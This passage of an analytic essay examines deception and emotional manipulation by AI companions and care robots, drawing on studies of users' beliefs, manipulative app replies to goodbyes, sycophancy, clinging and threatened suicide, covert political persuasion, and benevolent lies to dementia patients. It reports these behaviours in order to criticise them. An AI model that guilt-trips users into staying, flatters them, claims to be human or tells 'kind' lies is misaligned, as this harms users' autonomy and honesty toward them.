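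Banal deception, in this broad sense, does not always involve a false belief. The typing dots may make a user feel that someone is paying attention without making them believe that anyone is typing. But a chatbot's routine agreeableness could easily convince someone that a bad business plan is a good one. The term is useful for drawing attention to influences that people stop noticing, but researchers still have to ask what users believe to find out whether a particular influence deceives them.

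### What users believe

Serwis Naukowy UW, the science news service of Kaczmarek's university, has also published an article noting that it is largely unknown how many people with deep attachments to AI are deceiving themselves and how many are consciously engaging with fiction. The service calls for more research into this.

Some of the best evidence comes from a survey in *Digital Companionship*, in which Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) asked 101 Replika users and 101 ChatGPT users whether any existing robot or AI is sentient, meaning capable of experiences such as happiness and suffering. All the participants had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month.

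| Belief about AI sentience | Replika users | ChatGPT users |
|---|---|---|
| Some AI is already sentient | 27.7% | 8.9% |
| AI will become sentient | 55.4% | 58.4% |
| AI will never be sentient | 16.8% | 32.7% |

Replika users rated their own chatbot's sentience at 5.43 on average, while ChatGPT users rated theirs at 2.14. Replika users also rated their chatbot higher for having a mind and for being a person.

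These figures don't show how common such beliefs are among companion users in general. Manoli and colleagues recruited people through a survey platform and through social media groups for each chatbot, and such groups may attract enthusiasts. The figures also don't show that Replika caused the beliefs. Its users were more inclined to attribute consciousness and even spirits to machines in general, which may be part of why they chose it. There is some evidence that marketing contributes, though. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports the effect in its title, and gives Replika's slogan "The AI companion who cares" as an example of such presentation.

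The survey offers some evidence against Sparrow and Sparrow's argument. Nearly three quarters of the Replika users did not think any AI was sentient yet, but Replika users as a group reported far more love for their chatbot than ChatGPT users did, with an average rating of 6.61 against 2.44. In interviews with 30 participants, Manoli and colleagues found people who were deeply attached to a chatbot while denying that it had "real" human qualities. Users also liked its constant availability and endless tolerance, which a chatbot really does offer. So people seem able to get a lot from a companion without being deluded about it.

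But more than a quarter of a group is a lot of people who may be wrong about something so important. Users who correctly say that their companion isn't sentient may have other false beliefs about it. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) cites the philosopher Marchegiani's argument that such beliefs can lead people to apply social rules where they don't belong, even when they know they are talking to a chatbot. For instance, a user might feel that deleting the app without saying goodbye would be unkind.

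### Companions with a childhood

A companion can give the impression of being human without saying "I'm human", for example by mentioning what it did at the weekend or complaining of being hungry. Researchers have begun to check for this. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, includes questions about whether a companion appears to have emotions, hunger or tiredness, and whether it claims a personal history in the physical world. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) uses an automated judge to check chatbots' replies for invented memories, family and hobbies.

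If a user takes a companion's remarks about its weekend as ordinary conversation, the remarks falsely imply that it has a body and a past. But fictional characters need a past too, and a companion asked to play a pirate will naturally talk about its ship. Counting invented life stories therefore shows only how often users might be misled.

*EUDAIMONIA* also tests whether a chatbot says it is an AI when a user seems to be treating it as a real person. The signs include declarations of love, emotional dependence and a belief that the chatbot is sentient. This catches the most worrying case, in which someone sincerely believes the companion is real and the chatbot does not correct them. Its silence could then help to sustain a false belief, much as the tax adviser's silence did. But judging by the interviews of Manoli and colleagues, many of the people who tell a chatbot they love it probably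 know it is an AI. The test would still fail a chatbot that merely stayed in character when replying to one of them.

### "I'm a real person, you know"

"I'm a real person, you know" is the easier to judge of the two goodnight replies that make claims about the companion. In ordinary conversation, people would take it to mean that a human being was typing, which is false on any theory of machine minds. Even a behaviourist who thought the companion deserved to be treated as a person would mislead the user by saying this.

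If the user believes the reply, they have a false belief about what they are talking to, which is the mistake that disclosure laws are best placed to correct. The company has deceived them only if it intended the reply or knowingly tolerated it. A user who merely laughs hasn't been deceived, though the company may still have tried to deceive them. The reply doesn't fit neatly into Danaher's scheme, because the companion both claims a human life and conceals that it is a machine.

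### "I'll miss you"

It is much less clear what a user would take "I'll miss you" to mean. They may hear it as a line spoken by a character, or as a courtesy, like the good wishes on a leaving card from colleagues who barely know the person leaving. Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, whose work Danaher builds on, point out that people sometimes talk to be polite or build rapport. Someone who has just read a friend's bad poem, for example, might say, "You must have put a lot of work into it." If the user hears the companion's reply in either of these ways, they form no false belief about its feelings, so they aren't deceived.

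But some users will take it as a sincere report that the companion will feel their absence. Whether they are mistaken depends on what is true of machine minds. Babel and colleagues would place the reply at the top of their four levels of human-like deception. The lowest level covers machines such as robot vacuum cleaners, which make no claim to be like people. The second covers systems that have human features but remind users they are machines, and the third covers systems that talk as if they had aims of their own. Systems at the top level claim emotions or a lasting self, and Babel and colleagues would allow them only in rare cases, such as preventing a suicide. They say a machine can't at present have emotions, so the claim to have them must be false. But they also say they are agnostic about whether AI is sentient, and it is hard to see how they can be agnostic about that and still be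 sure that machines have no emotions.

The reply could more easily be true under Danaher's theory, but an ordinary chatbot probably fails his tests. It produces text when a message arrives and does nothing for that user until the next one, so nothing seems to happen overnight that could count as missing anyone. A defender might answer that a widower misses his wife even while asleep. But the widower also misses her when awake, whereas the chatbot is active only when the user is there.

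That still doesn't settle whether the chatbot has any feelings, and its maker may not know. Suppose the companion won't miss anyone, and the company intended users to think it would, without believing this itself. By Carson's definition, the company has deceived the users who take the reply literally. Mahon's definition also requires the company to have believed that the reply was false. If the companion did miss the user, the company would be like Sartre's prisoner, who accidentally told the truth.

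In each of these cases, though, the user is likely to think that the companion's words are good evidence of its feelings. The words are not good evidence, whether or not the companion has feelings, and a company that knows this and relies on the user's mistake is deceiving them about the evidence. The company could avoid this by having the companion say "Sleep well", which is just as friendly and makes no claim about what the companion feels.

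## Emotional influence on users who know they are talking to a machine

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found that popular companion apps often reply to goodbyes in ways that make leaving harder. This is the most direct evidence so far for the complaint that companions play on people's feelings to keep them talking. The researchers told participants in their experiments that the companion was an AI, so it's unlikely that anyone stayed because they thought they were talking to a human.

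### What the apps reply to a goodbye

People can leave a chatbot without a word, so the researchers first checked how often they say goodbye. They searched three sets of conversations for 60 farewell expressions, including abbreviations such as "gtg". Farewells appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, in 11.5% of 20,810 with a wellness companion called Flourish, and in 11.8% of 2,198 from an earlier experiment on loneliness. The rate passed 50% among some of the longest conversations. Longer conversations give people more chances to type "bye", which probably explains part of the increase.

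The researchers then tested six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. A language model, GPT-4o, played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, which then received a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". No real user wrote these goodbyes, although the abstract mentions "real farewells". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two coders sorted the ones they judged manipulative into six types.

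By this standard, 59% of the replies on PolyBuzz were manipulative, as were 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The average for the five was 37.4%. None of Flourish's replies were manipulative. Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and unlike the others it sold no premium extras at the time. It shows that a companion can be friendly and still let people leave, though one app isn't much evidence about what causes the difference.

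The coders agreed with each other almost perfectly, but their figures are still hard to interpret. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and some popular characters are meant to be jealous. Knox and colleagues mention one on Character.AI called "possessive boyfriend", whose users more or less asked for clinging replies. The audit also could not show whether the replies came from training, developers' instructions or imitation of human writing.

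### How people responded

In the main experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion built on GPT-4 for the study, and then had to say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five replies from the audit. Participants could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people only read a goodbye and one of the replies, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

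| Tactic | Reply tested | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time stayed | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 70 |
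| Pressure to respond | The companion acts surprised that the user is leaving and complains, "I didn't even get an answer!" | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Restraint | The companion grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going." | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3.2% | – | – |

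The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic. All five tested replies kept people longer than the neutral farewell did. The teaser about "one more thing" worked best. People who received it sent 3.6 further messages on average, compared with 0.23 after the neutral farewell. De Freitas and colleagues describe this as an increase of up to 14 times, but the multiple is so large because hardly anyone wrote anything after a neutral farewell. The teaser added less than a minute and a half to the conversation.

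Participants also rated how angry, curious or guilty they had felt when the reply arrived, and how much they expected to enjoy continuing. Curiosity helped to explain why people stayed after the teaser. Anger helped to explain the extra messages after each of the five replies, but not the extra time, which suggests that angry people wrote a quick retort and left. Guilt and expected enjoyment explained nothing. These statistical explanations are weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers varied the replies but only measured the feelings.

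The conversations suggest that politeness was another motive. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people kept writing after one of the five replies. Three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. One person consoled Jessie with "You have been more than enough". Another wrote, less gently, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

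In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the teaser worked equally well after five-minute and fifteen-minute conversations. It made people more curious than a neutral farewell did, but it didn't make them expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation more. So it would be hard for a company to defend the teaser as giving people more of what they like.

Replies that used begging or grabbing made people much more inclined to stop using the app. The teaser didn't, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. A company that only wanted to keep its customers would therefore have good reason to drop the crude replies and keep the teaser.

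These experiments lasted minutes, and no participant had talked to Jessie before. They can't show how such replies affect someone who has talked to the same companion for two years, or how they affect teenagers. People's guesses about whether they would leave an imaginary app are also weak evidence of what they would do.

If users say goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations, and 37% of the replies are manipulative, then very roughly 4% to 9% of conversations would include a manipulative reply. The two sets of figures come mostly from different apps, so the true share could be quite different. At 4%, someone who chats several times a day would get one about once a week.

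### Falsehood, pressure and curiosity

De Freitas and colleagues call all six tactics manipulation, but some of them may also deceive. The clearest case is "I exist solely for you", which is false when the character talks to thousands of people. "I need you" implies that the companion will suffer if the user leaves. Users who believe these claims have probably been deceived, while those who don't may still feel pressure to stay because it is unpleasant to walk away from a plea.

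The complaint about leaving too soon is milder. It implies that the companion has been getting to know the user and is disappointed, but it mainly makes leaving feel slightly rude. "I didn't even get an answer" also works mostly by pressuring the user. It would also be false if the companion hadn't asked anything, which is possible because every participant in that group received the same line.

The restraint reply doesn't deceive users, because nobody believes that a chatbot has grabbed their arm. It isn't coercion either, despite the researchers' label of "physical or coercive restraint", because the user can close the app without consequence. It is pressure in the form of make-believe, and between people who were enjoying a story it might not even be pressure. Ignoring a goodbye asserts nothing false, but it forces the user to break off in the middle of an exchange. Some replies that ignore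 a goodbye may be failures to register what the user wrote.

The third reply in the goodnight example, "After all the time I give you, you're leaving already?", implies both that the user is neglecting the companion and that they are leaving too soon. It resembles Ana's remark to her brother about the hospital, except that Ana had given up a week. As far as anyone can tell, the companion has given up nothing, because it had nothing else to do with the time. The user therefore owes it nothing, so any guilt they feel about owing it something is misplaced, and on most accounts inducing misplaced guilt is manipulation. A user who comes to believe that the companion gave up something for the conversations has also been deceived. Many users won't believe that, and for them the reply is manipulation without deception.

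The fourth reply, "Before you go, there's something I want to tell you", is almost the same as the teaser. It looks the most innocent of the four, and a friend at the door might say much the same. But a friend who wanted to be helpful would usually just say that the last train leaves at ten past eleven. The companion tells the user that there is a reason to stay but withholds it, so the user can't weigh it against going to bed. The reply is therefore not rational persuasion, even if the news turns out to be good.

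The fourth reply also deceives if the app has nothing to tell the user. In the experiment the line was scripted, so presumably there was no news until somebody asked and GPT-4 made something up. If an app does the same, the reply falsely implies that it has news, and users who believe it are deceived as well as manipulated. If the app has real news and saves it for the moment when the user tries to leave, the reply is manipulative but true. If the news matters and has only just arrived, the reply is neither manipulative nor deceptive.

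These verdicts assume that the replies occur because they keep people talking, and not by chance.

### Flattery, clinging and relationships with no natural end

A companion's reply to a goodbye affects the user within a minute or two, but Knox and colleagues are more concerned about what companions do over months. They present most of their claims as hypotheses, though they cite some evidence of flattery. One evaluation found sycophantic behaviour in about 58% of tested interactions with major language models, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after finding that it validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger. They can only suppose that people who get used to flattery will become less tolerant of disagreement from friends and family.

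They make a similar guess about companions that never get annoyed. Such a companion may correct its user's mistakes and still be so warm that ordinary people start to seem difficult. This would be harmful if it happened, but it isn't obviously deception or manipulation, since the companion says nothing false and doesn't pressure anyone.

There is better evidence that companions act clingy toward their users, though it comes from a small study. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with an AI as young adults, 13 of whom shared parts of their chats. One student told his companion that he was tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he began asking the companion what was worrying it. Another participant's companion kept asking whether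 she really loved him, no matter how often she swore that she did. A third participant tried to break up with a character taken from a novel, and it threatened to kill itself.

Chen and Hiniker call such behaviour "relationship-based deceptive patterns", borrowing designers' term for interfaces that work against their users. The term is slightly misleading here. The woman whose companion threatened suicide said that the threat frightened her although the companion was "not a real person", so it doesn't seem to have deceived her. "Manipulative" better describes the severe pressure it put her under. Since the researchers recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their relationships, the interviews don't show how common these experiences are.

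De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, suggests why clinging might work. People go to companions for comfort, but they also want to comfort a companion that seems distressed. Leaving then means losing a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need help. This could explain why guilt made no difference in a 15-minute chat with Jessie but might matter a great deal after a year.

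This remains a hypothesis, and De Freitas derives two predictions from it that nobody had yet tested: that guilt appeals will work better on people who are more attached to a companion, and that feeling responsible for the companion will help to explain why some users withdraw from other people. An older experiment described by Knox and colleagues gives the idea some support. People were less willing to switch off a small robot if it fearfully objected, and many of those who left it on said they felt compassion for it.

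Most friendships fade when someone moves away or has children, but an AI companion can continue for as long as its maker keeps it running, so a user who wants to stop sooner has to end the relationship. Knox and colleagues suggest that this burdens people, though they admit that human endings hurt too. The lack of a natural ending doesn't seem manipulative in itself, since nobody steers a person just by staying available. Using a person's reluctance to leave is different. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) reports that one service appealed to "the love that we shared" when users tried to delete their accounts.

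The donated chats that Nguyen and colleagues analysed show how hard it can be to tell clinging from kindness. One user told a companion, in the researchers' paraphrase, "I feel really guilty that I haven't made as much time for you". The companion had just expressed support and admiration, and hadn't reproached the user for anything. If warmth alone can make people feel guilty, removing every reproachful line would still leave some guilt, and it would be harsh to call the warmth manipulative for causing it.

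Nguyen and colleagues measured how often signs of overreliance and signs of harm appeared together, not whether one caused the other. Five conversation histories contained 61% of the messages that showed overreliance. The coders found only one instance of a user compulsively returning to the companion, but this behavior is hard to detect in transcripts because people don't usually mention it.

### Whether knowing protects people

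Jessie's users knew that they were talking to an AI, but the replies still kept them in the conversation longer. The teaser's effect isn't surprising, because curiosity about a message doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. Users also softened their goodbyes, probably out of habit, even though they had no reason to think that Jessie had feelings.

Longer relationships show the same thing. One man Chen and Hiniker interviewed said of his companion, "she actually knows that she's virtual and I also know it myself", but said he still felt that she existed. Some users find the knowledge itself painful. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) describes one such Character.AI user, whose chatbot claimed to be real, which made the user wish that it were.

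Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which labelling messages about public policy as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive, even though most participants believed the labels. This doesn't show that people were failing to protect themselves, because a good argument is equally good whoever wrote it.

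Knowing the purpose of a reply may help users more than knowing that a machine wrote it. In the study of the imaginary app, people who perceived more manipulation were more inclined to stop using the app, but this protects them only after the fact. One of the users quoted in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* understood the account-deletion message, and complained that the company knew it would upset children and make them reconsider at the last moment. Understanding a tactic lets people resent it and perhaps leave, but doesn't necessarily stop it from hurting them.

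### Hidden persuasion about politics

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot to use for a month, then divided them into three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unaltered chatbot, but one of them also had a single conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

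Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the differences were about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The chatbot raised the subject in only 3.4% of the hidden-persuasion conversations, and 40% of that group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. People who encountered it changed their views only slightly more, perhaps because a passing mention is much weaker than a sustained argument.

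People could tell that the open chatbot was trying to persuade them, and it persuaded them anyway. This result counts against the idea that influence is most powerful when nobody notices it. But the open conversation was closer to rational persuasion, at least where its arguments were sound, and there is nothing wrong with being convinced by someone who obviously wants to convince you. Giving in to an obvious guilt trip is different, because the person may not have been convinced of anything.

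The reassuring half of the result may not carry over to companions, for several reasons. A chatbot with a political aim has to wait for a suitable subject, but people talk to companions about their feelings, and a companion can express affection or need in every message. A companion's plea to stay also works without being hidden. Velez and colleagues studied an assistant that people had used for a month and were being paid to keep using, not a partner they had chosen. They also measured opinions about a policy, not whether people went to bed on time or felt able to delete an app.

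Two of their findings do seem relevant. People in the hidden-persuasion group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, much as begging and grabbing put people off the imaginary companion app. Their larger point, that experiments exaggerate an influence when they guarantee that everyone receives it, also applies to the farewell study. Its participants had to say goodbye and wait for the reply, while real users can close the app.

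### Comfort and loneliness

Defenders of companions can say that this leaves out why people use them. One woman told Chen and Hiniker that she had felt lonely while travelling and sent her companion a photo of the place. He recommended a restaurant nearby and said he had eaten there on a business trip. She knew he had made up the story, but for that moment she no longer felt alone. It is hard to see how he or the company wronged her.

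There is good evidence that such relief is real, at least briefly. De Freitas reviews experiments, some of them his own, in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. This seems to be mainly because people felt heard. The relief came back each day over a week but didn't build up. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 said without being asked that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Nobody can check what would have happened to them without it, but even a few such cases would matter a great deal.

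Other trials that De Freitas discusses are less encouraging. Texting every day with a randomly chosen fellow participant reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, though the human pairs had briefly met beforehand. In a 21-day trial with 183 people, daily chats with a companion had no overall effect on loneliness compared with playing word games. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chats.

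The main long-term worry is that time with a companion replaces time with people. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, users who were more involved with chatbots spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The associations were weak, and all three measures came from the same survey, so it may instead be that people who had lost touch with their friends turned to a chatbot. According to the summary of wider research in *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), companions can relieve loneliness in the moment, but heavy and dependent use may make it worse, especially for people with little human support.

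The case for warmth is therefore fairly strong over an evening but uncertain over a year. It does little to justify the replies to goodbyes, because a companion can be warm without them. Jessie's neutral farewell wished people a calm and peaceful day, and they left after 16 seconds. Knox and colleagues suggest that when a user is going out, a companion could tell them to enjoy the time with friends.

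Some users want a clingy companion and knowingly choose a possessive boyfriend character. Within the story, his jealousy is no more manipulative than a villain's threats in a film. But when the user stops playing and types that they have to be up at six, a reply in character is also a reply to a real person who wants to go to bed. An app could respect both wishes by letting him sulk in the story but having him accept a goodnight when the user really wants to leave.

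## Misleading or steering people for their own good in care

A user who has chosen a jealous character can stop the story and say goodnight, because they know it is a story. Some people can't keep in mind that something is pretend. *Robot Dilemmas*, a study by Redmalm, Iversen and colleagues based on 93 interviews at 13 nursing homes, describes a resident of a Swedish home who had a robot cat that the staff had permanently switched off. She praised it for being so calm, and kept cat food and a bowl of water for it in her room.

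Residents often forget what the cat is after staff tell them, and one assistant nurse said that staff could end up introducing the same cat several times a day. So most staff didn't keep correcting residents. Some played along with whatever the resident believed, and others actively kept up the illusion.

The difference between playing along and deceiving is small. One woman took her robot dog everywhere, so when it got dirty or broke, the staff replaced it with an identical one and pretended nothing had happened. Redmalm and colleagues point out that nobody told an outright lie. But the staff caused her to keep believing she had the same dog, which is deception on Carson's definition. Staff at another home deceived residents without words by gently tossing robot cats into their laps, so that the cats seemed to want company. It is harder to say that anyone deceives the woman with the switched-off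 cat, since the cat does nothing and she imagines the rest.

Staff also told the interviewers about lies that didn't involve robots, such as promising someone a visitor so that they would take a shower. In a British study that Redmalm and colleagues cite, only 1.8% of care-home staff said they never lied to residents. Deception of people with dementia by a robot would therefore add to an established practice.

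### The case for kind deceptions

Some roboticists think that robots should be able to deceive people for those people's own benefit. *A Taxonomy of Robot Deception and its Benefits in HRI* separates deception that benefits the robot from deception that benefits the person deceived. Shim and Arkin (2016) call the second kind "other-oriented". They tested it with elderly people, using a robot that gave deceptive feedback on a task combining movement and thinking, and concluded that it could help. A similar robot might falsely tell someone about to give up their exercises that they are doing better than yesterday.

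This classification is difficult to apply because several people often benefit from the same lie. *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction* (Adar, Tan and Teevan, 2013) defines benevolent deception as deception aimed at benefiting the user as well as the developer. If a care worker gets a resident to wash by falsely promising a visitor, the resident gets clean and the worker finishes on time. The Newcastle Model, a British approach to dementia care, accepts sparing use of "therapeutic" lies told in the person's interest but rejects lies that make people passive and easier to manage. The promise of a visitor could be either kind of lie, or both.

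Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell make a more general argument in a chapter on why robots need to deceive. They think that many small deceptions help people get along, and that a robot incapable of them could never fit into human company. They argue that we should morally assess the speaker's ulterior motive, meaning the goal that takes priority over the normal rules of conversation, rather than whether the words are true. Most people would judge a nurse in a similar way. But a robot's motive comes from whoever set it up. A care home could program the same sentence to comfort residents or to keep them quiet, and the residents couldn't tell which.

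*Robot Lies in Health Care* (Matthias, 2015) sets stricter conditions. According to the summary in *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (Cox, Cheong and Ooi, 2023), a robot's lie should serve the patient's best interests, increase the patient's autonomy, cause no harm and be transparent. The autonomy condition rules out many lies, such as one that keeps a frightened man in his chair, though it might allow one that gets him out into a garden he loves. The transparency condition is puzzling, because a lie that the patient sees through doesn't deceive him. It makes more sense if the patient agreed to the method beforehand.

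### The case against

Sparrow and Sparrow's charge that such comfort depends on delusion is stronger here than for people who know what they are talking to. Sharkey and Sharkey also worry that if a robot seems to understand and care, well-meaning people may trust it to give vulnerable people care and companionship that it can't provide. A daughter who sees her mother smiling at a robot seal may feel better about visiting less often, even though she knows it is a robot.

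Cox and colleagues point out that a comforting lie can stop working when repeated, so a robot would have to keep inventing new ones. It would also have to judge who can cope with the truth. Experienced staff told Redmalm and colleagues that residents have good days and bad days, and that a good day may be the right time to explain what the cat is. A robot that misjudged the day would be lying to someone who didn't need the lie. Cox and colleagues also suspect that carers resort to some deceptions because they are short of time and staff. If so, honesty was possible but would have cost more.

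People also find out that they have been lied to. A Swedish resident was given a robot cat as though it were alive. She stroked it and remarked that its ears felt a bit like plastic and that it might need a vet. Then she realised what it was and asked, "Why are you trying to trick me?" The assistant nurse who told this story heard it from a colleague, but it shows that someone confused enough to believe the cat is alive may still be able to recognise the deception and resent it.

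These robots can cause harm even when nobody intends to create a false belief or put pressure on residents. Some residents felt obliged to respond whenever their robot barked or meowed, and this distressed them, so staff turned off the sound.

### How much good the robots do

If the good it does can ever justify deceiving people, the size of the benefit matters. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle et al., 2017) reports one of the largest trials, which divided 28 Australian care facilities, with 415 participants, into three groups. One group had individual sessions with Paro, the robotic seal, one had a plush toy that looked like it, and one had usual care. The sessions lasted 15 minutes and took place three times a week for ten weeks. Paro did better than usual care on mood and agitation, but better than the toy only at keeping people engaged. Much of the benefit may therefore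 not depend on the movements and cries that make Paro seem alive.

A more recent trial had no group without the robot. In *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*, Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned six Japanese group homes to put Paro on a table in the common room for an hour either once or three times a week. Among the 85 residents analysed after a month, symptoms improved more with three sessions, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The burden that care workers reported fell significantly more in the three-session homes, by about 3.3 points on a scale that runs to 60. The pandemic cut the trial short, and the workers who gave the scores presumably knew how often Paro was used. If the result is right, the staff benefited most clearly, which isn't a bad thing but doesn't quite fit the term "other-oriented".

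Pooled trial results are not very encouraging either. Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, found 34 reports of randomised trials with 2,476 participants, including older people with dementia and children with autism or in hospital. Of seven outcomes, only neuropsychiatric symptoms, such as anxiety and delusions, improved significantly. The effect was small to moderate (0.44 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.84). It came from six studies, and when Kim and Jeon left out each one in turn, the effect stopped being significant in five of the six cases. The five trials that measured autistic children's social skills had only 151 participants in total and showed no clear benefit. Kim and Jeon conclude that the evidence doesn't yet support routine use.

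Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia*, found significant reductions in agitation and anxiety, but no significant reduction in neuropsychiatric symptoms overall and no improvement in quality of life. The two reviews share many trials, yet agitation improved significantly only in this one. The robots probably calm some people somewhat. Neither review pooled data on whether patients thought the robot was alive, so the results can't show whether the deception contributes to any benefit.

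### What people say they would want

People who work with pet robots tend to worry less about deception than philosophers do. In *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings*, care professionals and managers gave more weight to residents' wellbeing and saw a realistic appearance as an advantage. Cox and colleagues mention research in which people who were uneasy about robot pets mostly became comfortable after seeing them in use.

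People imagining themselves as the patient answer differently. In *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*, Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) asked 825 American adults (average age 64) how comfortable they would be if they had dementia and their main supporter let them believe that an artificial companion was a real human. Of the respondents, 69.3% said they would be uncomfortable, including 43.6% who said they would be very uncomfortable. People who reported memory problems answered much like the rest.

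These findings conflict less than they seem to. Mistaking a robot for a cat is a smaller error than mistaking one for a person, and might do less harm. The respondents were mostly white, well educated and used to computers, and none was known to have dementia. Some wrote that they couldn't predict how they would feel, and 16 thought they wouldn't care by then. Still, a resident's pleasure in the robot doesn't show that she would have agreed to the deception.

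What a lie is about also matters. Brewer Gillham (2024), in *Will humans accept robots that can lie?*, describes a study in which people judged three deceptive robots. To spare a woman with Alzheimer's disease pain, one robot told her that her late husband would be home soon. Participants were more accepting of this lie about the outside world than of robots misleading people about the robots' own capabilities. This finding is in tension with Danaher's view that a robot's show of feeling usually isn't deception.

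### A pill at eight o'clock

Suppose that Edith, who is 80 and has mild memory loss, doesn't want to take her blood pressure tablet. An assistive robot in her kitchen could try to change her mind in any of these ways:

- It says, "This is only a vitamin."
- It says, truthfully, "People who don't take these can have a stroke and never speak again."
- It lowers its head, sighs and says, "I was so hoping you would take it."
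- It says, "It's eight o'clock. You asked me to remind you about your tablet."

If Edith believes the first reply, whoever set the robot up to say it has deceived her. They have probably manipulated her as well, because they picked a lie to suit a woman who is happy to take vitamins. The lie could also be dangerous, since she might tell an ambulance crew that she takes no medicine. Nordgren (2017), in *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia*, discusses a similar case in which a carer says nothing and crumbles the pills into the patient's food. Nordgren thinks this comes close to coercion. Hiding the pills does leave even less choice than the lie, because Edith could still refuse a vitamin.

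The second reply is harder to classify. Suppose the tablets lower Edith's chance of a stroke this year from 4 in 100 to 3 in 100. That is a good reason to take them, and there is nothing wrong with helping her take it seriously. On Noggle's early account, the reply is manipulative if the people who wrote it wanted her to be more frightened than they thought the risk deserved. They also deceive her if she concludes, as they intended, that missing tonight's tablet will probably cause a stroke.

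The sigh puts pressure on Edith. If she knows that the robot can't be disappointed, the sigh manipulates her without deceiving her. But her memory is failing, and in a year or two she may believe that she has hurt its feelings. The same sigh would then deceive her too, provided its designers intended that belief or relied on it. A designer therefore can't decide permanently whether the sigh is deceptive, because the answer depends on how far her illness has progressed.

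If Edith really asked for the reminder, it neither deceives nor manipulates her. Suppose she and her nurse agreed that the robot would remind her twice and then message her daughter. The message makes refusing a little uncomfortable, but Edith chose that discomfort and can cancel the arrangement. It would become manipulative if the robot kept reminding her until she gave in, or made the cancel button hard to find.

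The reminder is also the only one of the four replies that leaves room to ask why Edith is refusing. The other three would only get her to take the tablet. Nordgren stresses that a "no" from someone with mild dementia can be quite rational, and thinks carers should normally accept it, at least for now. Perhaps the tablets make Edith dizzy, which a doctor could do something about.

Systems that steer people towards exercise or company raise the same questions, even when they sound harmless. Nordgren's examples of nudging include inviting someone into the garden to look at the roses because "I need your advice to prune them properly". If the speaker already knows how to prune roses, this is a lie as well as a nudge, even if it is kindly meant. In good weather, "It's a lovely day" would be true and would work nearly as well.

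### What consent in advance changes

Edith could agree in advance to more than reminders. While she still understands the question, she might tell her nurse that the robot can sulk if she won't take her tablet otherwise. If she remembers this when the robot sighs, she isn't deceived, and the sigh may still work, much as a placebo can when the patient knows it is one. She might even agree that the robot can call the tablet a vitamin if she ever becomes too confused to follow an explanation.

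Her consent wouldn't stop that last reply from being deception, but it could change whether the deception wrongs her. A surgeon still cuts a patient who has consented, but the consent keeps the cut from being an assault. Her consent would have to be fairly specific, though, because agreeing to a white lie about a tablet doesn't cover a machine posing as her sister.

But the later Edith may object. She may spit out the tablet and say that the robot is lying. Nordgren quotes British guidance from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, under which neither past nor present wishes automatically take priority. How strong the wishes are, how much the decision matters and how distressed the person is should all count. That seems right, and it means that advance consent can't justify ignoring whatever she says afterwards.

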